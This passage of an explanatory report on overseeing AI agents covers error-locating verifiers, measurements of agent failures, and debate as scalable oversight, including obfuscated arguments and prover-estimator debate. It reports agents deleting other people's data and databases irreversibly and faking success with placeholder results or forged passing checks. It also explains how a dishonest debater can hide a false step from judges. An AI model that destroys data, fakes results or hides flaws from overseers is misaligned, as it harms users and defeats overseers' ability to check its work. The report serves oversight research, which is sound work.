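| Gemini 3.5 Flash, one attempt | 67.4% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash chooses | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Scout chooses | 90.2% | 78.0% |

On Terminal-Bench, the gain from 81.8% to 90.2% amounts to seven or eight tasks. On SWE-bench, Scout's result is only 1.2 points above a single attempt by Gemini 3.5 Flash. On BixBench, choosing among 16 attempts raised the success rate from 50.1% to 53.2%.

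Models without special training can also improve results by choosing among attempts. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each Terminal-Bench task and raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. Perfect choices would have raised it to 92.1%. Scout's gain is larger, but it came from a different set of attempts.

These gains can't come from labeling conventions alone, because automatic tests decide whether an attempt succeeded. But they show that Scout can detect whether a whole run failed, which it could do without locating the error. The runs used to train Scout also came from versions of Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench. The researchers describe removing overlap with the training data for the localization test but not for this one, so Scout may have been trained on other attempts at some of the same tasks.

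### What agents did after their first error

Rahman and colleagues count an agent as having recovered if it eventually solved the task. By this measure, agents failed to recover in 69.5% of the 1,122 runs with a labeled error. The researchers used language models to check the agents' later reasoning for signs that they had noticed the mistake. In 38.5% of the runs, the agent never acknowledged it. Agents that noticed usually had an error message to go by, and they caught the mistake without one in only about one run in seven.

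Noticing an error did not seem to help agents recover from it. Within both software and computer use, recovery rates for agents that noticed and agents that didn't differed by no more than two points. Software agents overlooked 76% of their first errors but still solved 72% of those tasks. The researchers attribute this to tests, which expose mistakes the agent's reasoning misses and confirm fixes. Computer-use agents usually noticed their errors but rarely had such feedback, and they solved only 19% of the tasks.

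Another possible reason for the high recovery rate in software is that many of the labeled errors did little harm. Judging from the published percentages, agents solved about 78% of the software tasks in runs without a labeled error and 72% in runs with one. In computer use, the difference was much larger, about 52% compared with 19%. Rahman and colleagues call the first error the step that decides the run, a description that fits computer use far better than software.

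In about 43% of failed runs, the annotators found no first error. The researchers describe these as failures that build up through several weak decisions. A tool that looks for the first error has nothing to find in such a run, although the overseer still needs to know why the run failed.

Errors also cluster. In software, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some errors probably lead to others, but harder tasks also produce more errors throughout, so these figures don't measure how often one error causes the next.

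The end of a log is a poor place to look for the problem, because the last step was labeled correct in about 84% of failed software and computer-use runs. That figure includes runs with no labeled error, where every step counts as correct. Without them, it would be about 70%.

### Damage in runs scored as solved

A run can also pass its test and do harm along the way. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost. The test covered only the project, so the run counted as solved.

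Rahman and colleagues used language models to search every run for such actions. Their main judge flagged 65, most often overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). It classified all of them as unnecessary for the task and 75% as irreversible. In 97% of cases, the agent had not acknowledged any risk.

Irreversible damage was rare in solved runs. Of about 1,150 such runs, one judge found it in 3 (0.3%) and the other in 14 (1.2%). The researchers also found agents that faked success, for example by writing placeholder results or forging a passing check. This happened most often in open-ended tasks without an automatic check.

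Even a perfect search for the first error would miss many of these unsafe actions. The annotators labeled 54% of the 65 unsafe steps as correct, because a step counts as an error in TRAVERSE only if it leads the agent away from solving its task, and deleting someone else's data may not do that. Scout trained on labels of this kind, so flagging such a step would have lowered its reward.

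## Debate over long arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the methods described so far, a single reader, human or machine, usually goes through an output alone and names the step where it went wrong. Debate, a form of scalable oversight, has two models argue against each other, which gives each a reason to find the flaw in the other's argument. A human judge then has to rule only on the step the models still dispute.

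### Narrowing a dispute to one step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that people can't judge directly. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards that model. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

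A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give the example of a dispute about how many primes there are up to 20. There are eight, but the dishonest debater says nine and so must overcount somewhere. The honest debater challenges the claim that five of them are no greater than 10, and then the claim that two of those five are greater than 5. The judge only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10, where 7 is the only prime. If each challenge halves the disputed part, seven challenges are enough for an argument of 128 steps, and 20 for one of a million.

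Irving and colleagues imagine the same procedure for a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One debater says that Lemma 23.8 is the first mistake. The other replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they continue until they disagree about an inference simple enough for the judge to check. The debater who alleged the mistake can't keep moving on to other steps, because they have already said where the first mistake is. The researchers wrote that experiments were needed to find out whether people can reliably judge inferences full of unfamiliar terms.

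In theory, debate can settle questions whose full justification is far too long for anyone to read. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who always know which half of an argument contains the error. Debaters with limited computing power may not know, in which case they have to guess.

### Human debates about physics

At OpenAI in 2019, Barnes and colleagues tested debate with people standing in for the models. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued for different answers, one honestly and one dishonestly, before a judge who knew less physics. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts, and the reader has to work out what happens to the water level. The researchers wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time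 after at most ten minutes of reading.

Free-form debates fell short of this, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points. The researchers therefore had the debaters each state a few short claims, object to the other's, and then continue the debate on one disputed claim.

Dishonest debaters now exploited ambiguous wording. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with its air, and the debater could switch between these meanings depending on which claim was challenged.

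Researchers introduced cross-examination to stop debaters from switching between meanings of a claim. A debater can question a copy of its opponent as it was when it made a claim, before it knew where the debate would go. The copy must either stick to one meaning, which makes one of its claims false, or contradict itself. Nobody can copy a human debater, so debates between people had to approximate the rule, for example by replaying the debate from an earlier point after an unexpected answer.

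Cross-examination did not help with an argument about water squirting from two pipes. Barnes, who was playing both sides, was confident that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe and would make its water squirt farther. She was fairly sure the conclusion was wrong but couldn't find the flaw. Cross-examination can establish what each claim means, but the honest debater still has to know which one is false. The judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument, but would then have been weighing two whole arguments, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

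Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that what they call obfuscated arguments were a general problem. In such an argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are false, and neither debater knows which. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they were studying. Their evidence is a set of worked examples. They don't report how often such arguments fooled judges, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

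### One false step in a hundred

A simple recipe from formal logic lets a dishonest debater hide a flaw without knowing where it is. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true and that neither debater can settle. The debater then claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is false, the first claim is false. If A is true, the second is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and nobody knows which. The debater can split each claim again in a similar way, and after seven rounds there are 128 steps, one of which is false.

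Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one is false. If the honest debater can't tell which, challenging one step exposes the error 1% of the time, and challenging five different steps exposes it 5% of the time. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't improve the odds, since the debater has to guess the correct half each time. With 128 steps, finding the false one takes seven correct guesses, and the chance of that is 1/2⁷, or about 0.8%.

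Knowing that the conclusion is wrong does not improve these odds, because it shows only that an error exists somewhere. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater says it is prime, claiming that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which, and factoring it takes far too much computation.

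The honest debater can tell the judge that the argument must contain an error, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody can locate an error, dishonest debaters can win with obfuscated arguments, but honest debaters with long arguments will lose if the judge rejects an argument whenever the opponent insists that it has an error somewhere.

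Checking a few steps of a long argument barely helps the judge tell whether it is sound or has one false step. Suppose the judge considers these equally likely for a 100-step argument, then checks five steps at random and finds them all correct. The probability that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.95), or 51.3%.

The factoring argument would probably not fool a careful judge, since it looks quite different from an honest proof. The dishonest physics arguments were harder to recognize, because honest ones were also long and depended on many steps. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest arguments as trees, and each had more than 20 claims even with large parts missing. In one of them, the debaters' probabilities for the final claims differed by at most about four percentage points, so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

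### Probabilities instead of a named step

One early approach, presented in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), was to design debates that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation. The debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form a person could check, which is impractical for the very long arguments that debate is meant to handle.

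*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the honest opponent doesn't have to name the false step. One model, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true.

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator states the probability that it is right.
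2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims that together should settle it.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims. It can also express how they depend on each other, for example that exactly one of them is false.
4. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. This subclaim is the next to be split.
5. After each split, the estimator's earlier probability for the claim should match what its new probabilities imply. If they differ in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, it loses.
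6. At the end, the judge rules on the one remaining claim, and the score compares the estimator's probability with that ruling. Later rounds count for more, and whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.

An obfuscated argument might have ten subclaims of ten steps each, with one false step that neither model can find. The estimator assigns a probability of 0 to the conclusion and 1 to exactly one subclaim being false, so each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one subclaim and splits it into its ten steps, and the estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being true. These numbers are consistent, so the prover has gained nothing so far.

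If the prover now challenges 99% as too low for some step, it will be right 99 times out of 100 and gain 0.01 each time. In the remaining case the step is false, and the prover loses 0.99. Its average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0, so the estimator has defeated the argument without locating the error.

### What the theorem requires of an argument

An estimator could use the same numbers dishonestly against a sound argument. Suppose all 100 steps are true and the conclusion needs all of them. The estimator again says exactly one step is false and gives each step a 99% chance of being true. An honest prover who says 99% is too low is always right but gains only 0.01. As with a random challenge, the difference between an honest argument and an obfuscated one is one part in a hundred.

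The prover does better with an argument that doesn't depend on every subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this as a stability condition with a number ρ (rho), which requires that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the main claim's answer changes with probability at most ρ × ε. When a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10, because ten separate 1% risks can add up to 10%.

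Their example of a more stable argument is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds do. Overturning the majority would take errors in a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favorable ones. To deny the claim, an estimator must therefore be wrong by about 25% on the favorable studies, which is an error large enough for the prover to exploit. In this example, ρ is 4.

The theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of times the prover splits a claim.

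- If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable, it can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator.
- Whatever the prover does, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small term. This estimator needs more computation than the prover, but only by a limited factor.

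A prover trained well enough should therefore learn to answer correctly, because wrong answers lower its reward. If no stable argument is available for a true answer, the honest prover may lose, but the estimator can still defeat a false answer.

Stability also determines how much training the method needs. With ten subclaims per split and two splits, randomly chosen challenges expose an error about once in 10² = 100 debates. Prover-estimator debate needs a number of debates proportional to ρ², which is 16 if ρ is 4. For a proof in which every step must hold, ρ is 10 and the method has no advantage over random challenges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future methods could check mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

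The guarantee has practical limits. It covers average rewards over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong in a particular debate. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its method for constructing one needs the true answers, so nobody could use it. The bound on the estimator's computation also contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per split. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion.

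The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three of the people who wrote the July 2026 version found and corrected it.

### Objections from Barnes and others

Barnes replied in the comments to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which presented the method to other researchers. She praised the mathematics but did not think it should change many minds about how serious obfuscated arguments are. She thought the method did not solve the examples from 2020, where the difficulty was telling a long honest argument from an obfuscated one. A judge can always stay safe by rejecting both. She also objected that the stability condition, as originally defined, excluded arguments in which every step must hold. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but the method is then no more efficient than random challenges,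 so most of her objection still applies.

How well debate works here depends heavily on how often a true answer has a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving say one exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the answer, but someone still has to judge whether the evidence is independent. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on separate lines of evidence.

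The estimator also has to be as good as the prover at telling where the argument is false. Otherwise, the probabilities in the example above would no longer protect it. Irving replied to one commenter that the two should be the same model or similar models, and that a stronger prover could make arguments the estimator can't defend against. Another commenter asked what happens if human judges are biased in a consistent direction. Irving called this a big issue that needs more work.

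### Experiments in 2026

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to play prover and estimator on questions about long texts, with larger models in place of the human judge. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover hardly changed its behavior. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters showed no clear improvement either. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 50%.

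Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn through reinforcement learning. The small models may also have been too weak for the task, since they struggled even to split a claim sensibly. The debates were short and contained no deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment did not test whether the method defeats obfuscated arguments.

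Short debates between stronger models can help human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Their accuracy did not improve when a single model argued for one of the statements. Results were mixed when models were the judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

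The human judges were still right less than 60% of the time, far below the 90% that Barnes and colleagues had aimed for. Each debater had only three turns of up to 100 words, which leaves little room to hide a flaw. Carro and colleagues cite other work from 2026 in which training with debate made models more accurate at mathematical reasoning, although the debaters also learned to exploit weaknesses in the judge.

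### Reading every step or checking a sample

In process supervision, a labeler who can judge the steps reads them in turn until one is wrong, so the method doesn't depend on a debater to find the error. But the first annotators in *Hard2Verify* took about ten minutes per step, and at that pace an argument of 100 steps would take about 17 hours.

Random spot checks need nobody to know where the error is, but they work well only if the argument is short or contains many errors. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate has much the same limit when the debaters can't find flaws. If m of an argument's n steps are false and an overseer checks k different steps at random, the probability of checking at least one false step is

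P = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps from n. With one false step this is simply k/n, so a 95% chance of finding the error in a 100-step argument takes 95 checks. With ten false steps, 25 checks are enough. These figures assume that the overseer always recognizes a false step. If the overseer recognizes only 60% of them, five checks expose a single error 3% of the time, and checking all 100 steps exposes it 60% of the time.
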